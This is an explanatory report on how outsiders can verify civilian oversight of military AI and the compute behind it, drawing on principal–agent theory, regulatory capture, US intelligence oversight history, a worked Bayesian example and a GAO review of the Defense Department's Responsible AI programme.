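# Verifying civilian oversight of military AI and the computing power behind it

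## What are civilian oversight, verification and AI-relevant compute?

Civilian oversight of military AI is the ability of bodies outside the chain of command, such as legislatures, auditors and courts, to find out what armed forces do with artificial intelligence, judge it independently and force a correction. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another party's claim is true without taking its word for it. It may be difficult for anyone outside a government to verify its claim that its military AI is under civilian oversight, because many of the programmes are secret and the computers they run on often belong to private companies.

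Verifying civilian oversight of military AI depends partly on hardware. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and inspectors can in principle count both. But verification also depends on establishing who may give orders, who may ask questions and what happens when the answers are bad, which inspectors can't learn by counting chips.

### Control and oversight

Civilian control is the power of civilian political leaders to direct the armed forces. In his influential book *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, treats civilians as a principal and the military as their agent, much as an economist treats an employer and an employee. The employer delegates a task and then has trouble telling whether the employee is doing it properly. Soldiers usually know more about war than ministers do, which makes it even harder for ministers to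 judge their work.

The essay *Agency Theory*, which assesses Feaver's book with African democracies in mind, describes the steps in his theory. Civilians first choose how to monitor the military, with methods that range from narrow rules of engagement to audits and public hearings. Officers then decide whether to "work", meaning to pursue what civilians asked for, or to "shirk". Even an army that fights hard in a campaign its government did not want is shirking. The officers' choice depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', whether they expect civilians to notice shirking, and whether they expect to be punished for it. Unlike other principal–agent theories, Feaver's does not assume that shirking will be punished, because the military holds the weapons.

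Civilian oversight does not assume that civilians know best. Feaver and Richard Kohn, in a 2021 article that appears in a National Defense University course reader, trace civilian authority to the electorate, which they call the ultimate principal. Elected civilians "have a right to be wrong". Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a nested delegation of authority from voters to politicians and from politicians to soldiers.

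Control can be strong while oversight is weak because the chain has two links. A president may direct the army firmly, but the president is also an agent, and the link between voters and president may be weak. In *Institutions of democratic control and oversight*, Ladwig and Mukherjee write that institutions of control direct the armed forces, while institutions of oversight supervise them. They concede that the functions overlap, since a defence ministry does both, but audit offices only supervise. They also note that civilian control does not require democracy. China and Vietnam have it under a single party, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have it under monarchs.

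Better monitoring technology may not help voters much. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) examined new tools that let civilian leaders watch operations. They expected more tacit bargaining between the president and commanders as officers felt their autonomy shrink. In their account, the extra information goes to the president. A legislature benefits only if the president shares that information or the law requires it.

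A surveillance programme of the early 2000s shows how wide the gap can get. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency of the US Defense Department, to intercept certain international communications without a court order. Five inspectors general described the arrangement in their 2009 *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. According to his former White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, he also personally decided every request to give access to someone who did not work on the operation, including Justice Department officials. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told his staff that they would do what the president had authorised and "not one photon or electron more", which is a very pure case of what Feaver calls working.

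Few people outside the executive knew about the programme. According to the *Unclassified Report*, White House officials and Hayden briefed four members of Congress in October 2001. From January 2002 to January 2006, the White House told only two members of the court that issues foreign-intelligence warrants about the programme, presiding judge Royce Lamberth and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* quotes the letter, which Rockefeller later released. In the longer extract in Media Matters (2006), he explains that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security restrictions stopped him from consulting staff or counsel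 on his own.

His Republican colleague Pat Roberts recalled that Rockefeller raised no objection at their many joint briefings and voiced a good deal of support, according to the Washington Times (2005). The two accounts conflict on what Rockefeller thought of the programme, but not on whether he had the means to examine it. The NSA's own inspector general did sample the files on surveillance targets, but that office is part of the agency. A few members of Congress and two successive presiding judges were told about the programme, which is much less than examining it.

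### A working test

Saying that a system is under civilian oversight makes several claims at once, and some can be true while others are false. Ladwig and Mukherjee judge legislative committees by their scope, access to information, supporting staff and procedural powers. Independence should be a fifth criterion because, as they note, active and retired officers dominated the committees that oversaw Russia's military even when the country still counted as a democracy. The rest of this report uses these five criteria to test civilian oversight.

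| Part | Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Does the law charge a civilian body outside the command chain with examining this system? | Statutes, committee remits, the jurisdiction of courts |
| Information | Can that body get the records, people and sites it asks for, secret ones included? | Its requests, with the replies and refusals |
| Independence | Can it reach a conclusion that the military, the leader or the supplier dislikes? | Who appoints and pays its members, and who employs them afterwards |
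| Capacity | Does it have the staff, technical skill and time to use what it gets? | Staff lists, security clearances, the technical quality of its reports |
| Power to compel change | Must anyone act on what it finds? | Programmes that stopped or changed because it objected |

A system passes only if all five answers are yes. Without a mandate, oversight is absent. If only independence is missing, oversight may be captured, meaning it operates but consistently serves the people it should be checking. The NSA programme fails on information and capacity, even before considering power.

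Failures like these are common. In *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023), Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald observe that many legislatures lack security clearances, subpoena power and adequate staff. Ladwig and Mukherjee cite a comparison of 15 democracies in which only Germany and the United States, where the NSA programme ran, came close to the ideal of an empowered legislature.

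An oversight body can have access to classified material and still be barred from learning about a particular operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for offensive use. Of the oversight bodies it examines in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The statutes that give these bodies access to classified material often also withhold particular ongoing operations from them. Malik and colleagues add that no congressional committee was told about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, before its release. That claim deserves some caution because no authorisation record is public and it relies on journalists' reconstructions.

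An oversight body's power to compel is the hardest part of oversight to assess from the outside. According to Ladwig and Mukherjee, the defence committee of India's parliament made 2,718 recommendations between 1999 and 2019, and the defence ministry accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with an average of 55 per cent across all ministries. This acceptance rate is weak evidence of the committee's power. Its recommendations are not binding and it cannot summon the defence minister or the service chiefs, so it has good reason to recommend things the ministry already meant to do. A single case in which the ministry gave up something it wanted would be better evidence that the committee can compel it to act.

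### What armed forces use AI for

In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) describe AI as a general-purpose technology and caution that military AI and autonomous weapons are different categories. Most military AI does not fire weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and some do so by fixed rules with no AI in the modern sense, such as a ship's gun that fires at whatever its radar classes as an incoming missile.

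Targeting support is the use closest to the weapon. Software combines images, intercepted signals and other data to propose targets, which a person then approves or rejects. In intelligence analysis, models transcribe, translate and sort more material than analysts could read. Planning tools compare possible operations, estimate supplies or simulate an opponent's responses. The armed forces also use language models for office work, as any large employer does, to draft letters, summarise documents and write code.

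These uses carry very different risks, yet one general-purpose model can serve several of them. A model that an army bought to summarise personnel files can also summarise intelligence on a proposed bombing target. An overseer who approved it as office software might never learn of the second use. The five questions therefore apply separately to each use of a system.

### Chips, models and counting

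Computing power, or "compute", comes from chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Data centres house, power and cool these chips. AI-relevant compute means enough of these chips and data centres to train or run advanced AI models. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a query or label an image.

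The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rough estimate for a training run multiplies four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, ran at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. These are round numbers for illustration, but the same calculation lets anyone who knows how many chips an organisation has, of which type and for how long, set an upper limit on the training it could have done.

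The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to base verification on compute. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically conspicuous. Suppliers can refuse access to hardware. Operations and memory can be measured. Production is concentrated, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

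Software has almost none of these properties. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original untouched and creates no record at a factory or customs office. Inference also takes little compute, about two operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a handful of chips with enough memory can run the copy.

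A chip count can reveal only part of an army's use of AI. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of chips used for several months. Training a frontier model takes that much compute, but running a targeting model on a few servers at a headquarters takes far less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the idea of capping compute for military systems alone, on the hypothesis that compute tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Small models that do dangerous jobs would be evidence against that hypothesis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the concern that nominally civilian compute could do military work, which a count of chips on military bases would miss.

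The concentration that makes chips easier to count also ties governments to a small group of suppliers. State–producer fusion means ties of contract, ownership, personnel or legal compulsion that leave AI producers (the companies that build the models, chips and data centres) little independence from the state, or the state little independence from them. A ministry may be able to dictate to a company, or it may rely on one supplier so heavily that it can no longer refuse that supplier anything. An ordinary purchase is not fusion, as long as both sides could still walk away. Fusion weakens oversight because producers hold much of the evidence, in sales records, usage logs and the memories of engineers, and an overseer should trust that evidence less when the producer cannot risk displeasing the state.

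### Who needs the evidence

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification of AI could help leaders by detecting violations of an agreement, deterring them, and letting parties demonstrate that they comply. Other people also have an interest in verification, and what counts as good evidence depends on who is asking for it.

A country's own public and legislature want to know whether someone with the authority to stop a programme has examined it properly. Much of the evidence can stay secret if the public and legislature have grounds to trust the people who see it. Malik and colleagues point out that a state could assemble a complete internal record of who authorised a cyber operation, good enough for an international tribunal, without showing any of it to its own parliament.

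Rival states care about each other's capabilities and promises. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. A rival must confirm that the other side's declared uses of compute are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared uses, such as a hidden data centre left out of an otherwise accurate declaration. The approval of a foreign parliamentary committee will not reassure a rival much about either.

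The producers and their staff want to know whether the military uses their product on the agreed terms. Employees may also want to know whether their managers are telling the government and the public the truth. Employees can also provide evidence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with personnel are two of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose, and among the few that need no new technology. Companies will resist any inspection that could leak their model weights or code.

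Verification that serves one of these audiences can fail to help another, or even harm it. A device that reassured the US government about the use of Chinese chips would give Chinese citizens no information about who may order that use. In a RAND working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and centralise power. One of their safeguards requires several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government can use the monitoring equipment for its own ends.

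## How does captured oversight differ from absent oversight?

A military AI programme can run uncorrected for years when oversight is either absent or captured. An outsider can usually find out whether an overseer exists by reading the statutes. It is harder to find out whom the overseer serves, because a captured committee may publish the same report as an honest committee that approves of the programme.

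Absent and captured oversight also need different remedies. A legislature can fix absent oversight by passing a law that creates a mandate, but giving new powers to a captured committee may only strengthen an ally of the armed forces.

### Capture theory

The theory of capture began with the regulation of industry. Stigler (1971), an economist, asked why governments regulate some industries and who gains. He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, whereas the usual view was that regulation protects the public when markets fail. A state can give firms money or keep their competitors out of the market, and firms can give politicians things they want in return.

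According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, producers tend to win this exchange because a compact group of firms can organise to lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials jobs after they leave politics. Consumers are scattered and poorly informed, so they rarely organise. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although it is closely tied to the idea.

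The theory needs some adjustment to fit military oversight. Unlike firms, the armed forces want budgets and freedom of action more than profit. The firms Stigler described also sought rules that would shut out rivals, while a military and its AI suppliers would usually prefer less scrutiny. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this second pattern "corrosive capture", in which organised firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. Their general definition covers both patterns. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

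Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency. Because the distinction depends on results rather than motives, a regulator that cared only about the industry could still be weakly captured if its work did the public some net good. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. By the same reasoning, a defence committee that approves most programmes with little scrutiny but occasionally stops a dangerous one is probably worth keeping.

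Captured oversight could be worse than none, because people who see a committee at work have less reason to demand an overseer than people who can see that nobody is watching. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised the railroads. In the letter, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

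Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, describes "cultural capture", which produces the same outcomes as traditional capture without corruption. His subject was financial regulation before the crisis of 2007–2009. As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, as having higher status, or as part of their social circle.

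In the oversight of military AI, a legislator who once served as an officer may still think of the armed forces as "us", and a committee aide with no training in machine learning may defer to a famous laboratory's chief scientist. Military experience can also make an overseer better informed, even as it makes them less independent. Zegart reports in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that typically a third or more of the members of Congress's armed services committees have had military experience, and a staff member told her that such people at least know the rank structure and can start asking questions.

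### Agreement is weak evidence of capture

An overseer may agree with the armed forces because they are right, so agreement alone does not show capture. This objection applies especially to cultural capture, since Engstrom (2013) finds that capture without material rewards starts to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas. He adds that people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest.

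Stigler's method made the problem worse. In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By that rule, any regulation that benefits an industry was meant to do so. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

A workplace standard for cotton dust shows how easily this reasoning can go wrong. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it. He presumed that they liked it because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss accept that he could be right, but the standard could also have survived because of inertia, the many vetoes in American lawmaking or public support.

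They answer the objection with a standard of proof. A person who alleges capture should do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring about the move, and that its actions could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

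Suppose a law requires a committee to review safety tests of a targeting system before the army uses it. The law provides the definition of the public interest that the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The second part would require evidence that the committee used to demand test results and has stopped. For the third, an investigator would need evidence such as messages showing that the supplier's lobbyists asked for this change before it happened. A committee member who later takes a job with the supplier had a possible motive, but Carpenter and Moss don't accept motive as a substitute for evidence of action.

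In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes statutory intent as one way to define the public interest. This works less well for new technology. If legislators wrote a statute before anyone imagined a language model proposing targets, it may contain no clear intent for the committee to abandon.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that it is hard to isolate the cause of a regulatory decision, because such decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation.

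Perhaps no case meets the standard without dispute. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until it was abolished. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points to a footnote in which they admit that proof the airlines caused the policy "remains elusive". They accept that their approach may miss real cases because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

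That standard is reasonable for a scholar making an accusation, but too demanding for a public deciding how far to trust a secret committee. Classification hides the evidence that would satisfy the third part, such as private messages and abandoned lines of inquiry. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that a committee is independent, and the public can only estimate how likely capture is.

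### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer also needs a way to learn that a programme has gone wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

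McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress relied mostly on "fire alarms", responding to complaints rather than patrolling for problems, and had good reason to. Patrols take time and often find nothing that voters care about. When a constituent complains, a legislator can solve the problem and take the credit. Congress might therefore have been overseeing agencies efficiently when it seemed to neglect them.

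Later researchers have found more patrolling than that account suggests. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that patrols had become more prominent than fire alarms in the domestic policy areas he studied. The most frequent technique was ordinary communication between congressional staff and agency personnel, which leaves little public trace. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) also finds that Congress oversees the executive more often and in more ways than scholars had considered.

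According to a Lawfare review of his later book, *Spy Watching*, Johnson concludes that the two congressional intelligence committees reliably respond to crises but rarely make routine checks. Zegart's evidence suggests that intelligence oversight lacks the conditions that either method needs.

Routine inspections require legislators who want to do them. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. Members of the intelligence committees must master technical material that they can't discuss with voters. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director who later ran the CIA, told her that no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved by serving on one of these committees.

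Her counts are consistent with that. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Banking Committee. Only 2 of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency.

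Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders noticing a problem and reporting it. Farmers notice when a subsidy fails to arrive, and their associations know whom to call. Few people can tell that a secret programme has harmed them, and few organisations exist to complain on their behalf. Zegart counted 1,101 groups concerned with foreign policy of any kind among the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory. If a classified AI system wrongly marks someone as a target, that person is even less likely to complain, because they probably live abroad and may never learn that software was involved.

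Anderson (2011) points out in his review, *"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart*, that hearings are a crude measure of oversight because bad oversight can involve plenty of activity. He still thinks comparing them is informative, because good oversight requires some minimum of attention. Zegart herself raises a more awkward problem with the measure, which is that officials may drop a bad idea because they expect a hostile hearing. This "anticipatory oversight" can be powerful but look from the outside like no oversight at all.

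Overseers may also find a problem but be unable to force a change because they don't control the money. In Congress, some committees examine programmes and separate appropriations committees fund them. Officials who dislike the intelligence committees' verdict can quietly appeal to the appropriators, who have little time to look closely. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice, with bipartisan support, to kill a secret satellite programme. Its cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriations committees overruled the votes.

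Zegart doubts that openness alone would fix much. Even if the executive told Congress everything at once, the value of the briefings would still depend on how good the members' questions were. Anderson adds that members have reasons not to want the briefings. They get little credit for asking good questions in secret, and if the programme becomes a scandal, they share the blame because they knew about it.

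These findings apply best to classified AI programmes, and less well to weapons that the armed forces buy openly. Zegart contrasts secret satellites with the F-22 fighter, for which contractors could lobby publicly and vigorously. Contractors lobby over intelligence programmes too, but much less. If that pattern holds for AI, oversight is more likely to be neglected in secret programmes and captured in open programmes with large contracts. The two categories will overlap, because a supplier can still lobby the few members who know about a secret contract.

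### Two histories

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which operated from 1946 to 1977, was one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever created. It oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons and later promoted and regulated nuclear power. The committee had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Some members stayed long enough to become experts. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, served from the committee's early days until he left Congress at the end of 1974. On paper, the committee had a mandate, information, capacity and the power to compel change.

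The committee's independence was doubtful. Its leaders often wanted the commission to do more, faster. In 1949 the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, which the commission's scientific advisers opposed. The committee later championed civilian reactors and backed the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Critics accused it of promoting what it was meant to oversee. Congress broke up the commission in a 1974 law that separated regulation from promotion, and abolished the committee three years later.

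The record doesn't all point towards capture. In 1956 the commission declined to publish a report in which its own safety advisers raised doubts about a reactor planned near Detroit. Senator Clinton Anderson, who then chaired the committee, protested, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers to make their safety reports public. Committee members also held public hearings that year on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, an uncomfortable subject for the commission.

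Capture is hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made promoting nuclear power national policy, so a committee that promoted it was arguably carrying out the law. In 1946 there was also barely a private nuclear industry that could have captured the committee. Kwak's idea of a shared outlook fits better, because members believed in atomic energy before many companies had much money at stake in it. The committee seems to have been poor at judging whether the programme should grow, but better at judging whether the commission was being candid about it.

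Oversight of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the same period left a much thinner record. Johnson calls the years from 1947 to 1974 the "Era of Trust". The White House approved most CIA activities, and the agency reported them in broad outline to small House and Senate subcommittees. He describes the reports as sketchy, perfunctory and often unwanted. In 1973 John Stennis, one of the leading Senate overseers, said "No, no, my boy, don't tell me" when the agency's director, James Schlesinger, tried to give him a full account of its foreign operations.

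Oversight formally existed in this case, since the subcommittees were in place and Stennis had a mandate. He had the authority to ask, and the agency had not refused him anything, at least on that occasion. He chose not to ask, perhaps because he trusted the agency or didn't want to share responsibility for what it did. When an overseer chooses not to ask, the record looks almost the same as if there were no overseer.

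Journalists raised the alarm late in 1974, when the *New York Times* reported allegations that the CIA had spied inside the United States. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church, known as the Church Committee, and other government inquiries began to examine the intelligence agencies. They uncovered assassination plots against foreign leaders, illegal mail opening, and intelligence files on more than a million American citizens. The Church Committee also studied a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) campaign of smears against political activists, which began in 1956 and ended in 1971, several years before the committee examined it.

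Congress then created the oversight bodies that had been missing. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress set up the foreign-intelligence court that President Bush's surveillance programme later bypassed.

A careful reader in 1970 could have used the atomic energy committee's long public record to argue about whom the committee served. The public record on the CIA was much thinner, and the reader could not have told from it whether the agency was behaving perfectly or plotting assassinations.

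### Four ways to fail

Oversight can be obstructed or incapable as well as absent or captured, and each failure tends to leave different evidence. It is obstructed when officials refuse or ignore a mandated body's requests for information. It is incapable when a body has both mandate and access but lacks the staff, skill or time to use them.

| Failure | Trace it leaves | What it can be mistaken for | Remedy |
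|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No statute or committee remit covers the activity, and nobody outside requests records or reports on it | Effective oversight that is itself secret, or officials who behave well because they fear a future inquiry | A law that gives a named body the mandate |
| Obstructed | Dated requests followed by refusals, delays or heavy redactions, and public complaints from the overseers | A party-political quarrel or, if the refusals are secret, absence | Enforceable rights of access, with deadlines and a penalty such as withheld funds |
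| Incapable | Officials deliver the files, but few people read them and the resulting reports repeat the agency's own account | Capture, because the overseer rarely objects | Technical staff, security clearances, longer service on committees and help from auditors |
| Captured | Regular hearings, good access and competent reports, with findings that seldom cost the overseen body anything | Effective oversight of a well-run programme | Changes to who appoints, pays and later employs the overseers, rival reviewers or, in strong cases, replacement of the body |

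Obstruction usually leaves the clearest record, because people who don't get an answer tend to complain. It is also common enough to be part of intelligence agencies' culture. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), many, if not most, intelligence officials have regarded congressional demands for intelligence as unwelcome and somehow illegitimate.

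Officials can obstruct an overseer by lying, which leaves no refusal on file. In the 1980s, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, ran a privately financed covert operation to support rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had passed legislation restricting such support. Johnson recounts that the staff met the leaders of both intelligence committees face to face and denied that the operation existed. Until a Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986, the file would have shown only that the committees had asked about the operation and received an answer.

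Incapable and captured overseers are easy to confuse, since neither objects much. One way to tell them apart is to give them the resources they lack and see whether they ask better questions. But the agency they oversee may have caused the shortage. Zegart writes that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency that works for Congress, stayed out of the CIA and many other intelligence agencies for more than 40 years, at the insistence of those agencies and the Justice Department. An agency that denies its overseers the auditors' help has deliberately weakened oversight, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss would want to see before calling it capture. The security rules that stopped Senator Rockefeller from consulting his staff weakened oversight in the same way.

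Remedies for one failure can also cause another. Congress limited how long members could serve on its intelligence committees, and many people believe the purpose was to keep them from growing too close to the agencies. The limits also left the committees with less experience. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 per cent of Senate Intelligence Committee members served for at least ten years, compared with 30 per cent on Armed Services. Zegart doubts the official reason, since Congress never limited terms on the armed services committees, where members could just as easily grow close to the people they oversee. She suspects that members wanted a quick way out of an unrewarding job. A committee that rotates its members to prevent capture will need permanent expert staff to remain capable.

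Reform is slow even when the problem is clear. Simon (2013) found that the public had pressed for changes to the executive branch but was much less interested in changing Congress, and that the executive was not eager to give its overseers more power.

### An illustrative calculation

The example below shows how an outsider can work out how much a reassuring report should change their mind. Its figures are made up and don't estimate the condition of any real committee. Suppose the outsider starts with a 0.5 probability that oversight of a military AI programme is effective, 0.3 that it is captured and 0.2 that it is absent. For simplicity, the example leaves out obstructed and incapable oversight.

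An annual report then appears, stating that an independent review found no serious problem. An effective overseer of a reasonably well-run programme would probably issue such a report, and a captured overseer would be just as likely to, so the likelihood is 0.9 in both cases. If no overseer exists, the report is improbable, but a ministry might present its own review as independent, so the likelihood is 0.05.

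Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For effective oversight the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For capture it is 0.27 and for absence 0.01. Dividing each by the total of 0.73 gives about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01.

Suppose the overseer later publishes an adverse finding, and the military changes the programme because of it. If the likelihood of this is 0.6 under effective oversight, 0.1 under capture and zero under absence, repeating the calculation gives a probability of about 0.91 for effective oversight, 0.09 for capture and 0 for absence.

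| | Effective | Captured | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of a clean report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the report | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of an adverse finding that changes the programme | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Probability after the finding | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |

The clean report nearly rules out absent oversight, but it doesn't help distinguish effective oversight from captured oversight. The odds of effective oversight over capture are 5 to 3 both before and after the report, and more clean reports wouldn't change those odds. After 20 of them, the probability of capture would be about 0.375, slightly higher than after the first, because the reports would have eliminated the remaining chance of absence.

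The adverse finding helps distinguish effective oversight from captured oversight because a captured overseer is much less likely to produce one. But a captured committee might occasionally stage a minor defeat for the military to protect its own reputation. If this raised the likelihood of an adverse finding under capture from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of effective oversight after the finding would be only about 0.71. The finding is therefore stronger evidence when the resulting change was expensive for the military or its supplier, because a captured committee is less likely to stage an expensive defeat.

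Silence can count as evidence too. Suppose that several years pass after the clean report with no adverse finding, and that the public would have heard about any that was made. The likelihood of this silence is 0.4 under effective oversight, 0.9 under capture and 1 under absence, so the probability of capture rises to about 0.56 and that of effective oversight falls to about 0.42. If the state classifies adverse findings, however, the public would see the same silence under an effective overseer as under a captured one, and would learn almost nothing from it. An effective overseer of a secret programme therefore has a reason to disclose that it forced a change, even if the details stay classified.

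## What does the United States record show overseers can see?

Overseers of the US military have published several adverse findings about its use of AI, so outsiders have more evidence than a series of clean reports would give them. It is much harder to find a case in which the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave up something it wanted because of one of those findings.

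### Who may ask, and for what

Of the bodies that check military AI, only Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's auditor, are outside the department.

| Body | What it may demand | Main limit | Outside the department? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | The majority party controls the subpoenas | Yes |
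| GAO | Records from any agency, and it can sue to get them | The president can block suits over foreign-intelligence records, and nobody has to follow its recommendations | Yes |
| Courts | Evidence that bears on a case | Somebody with a legal right to sue must bring the case | Yes |
| Inspector general | Department records, plus documents from contractors by subpoena | The secretary can halt work that touches operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress | No, but has some independence by law |
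| Director of operational test and evaluation | Test plans and results from major programmes | The secretary decides how many staff the office has | No, but reports to Congress as well |
| Responsible-AI staff | Cooperation from the services and agencies | Their authority comes from internal policy | No |

The inspector general's independence depends partly on job security. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the department's inspector general, and more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required notice, but she declined to reinstate anyone.

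Courts are the most independent of these bodies, but they rarely get to examine targeting. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen who was reportedly on a government kill list, asked a federal court to intervene. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the father had no standing to sue on his son's behalf and that the choice of military targets abroad belonged to the elected branches. A person whom an AI system wrongly marks as a target would face the same obstacles.

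The responsible-AI staff work for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the adoption of AI across the department. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division had the task of speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and of "streamlining" policy barriers. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion and regulation until Congress broke it up. Because the responsible-AI staff answer to the secretary whose programmes they check, their work is part of civilian control of the military and cannot provide civilian oversight.

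### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the fullest public account of how the department governs its AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the review in its report on the fiscal year 2025 defence bill. GAO examined how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The programme is based on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum by the deputy secretary of defence, and on a 2022 plan that divides the work into 64 "lines of effort".

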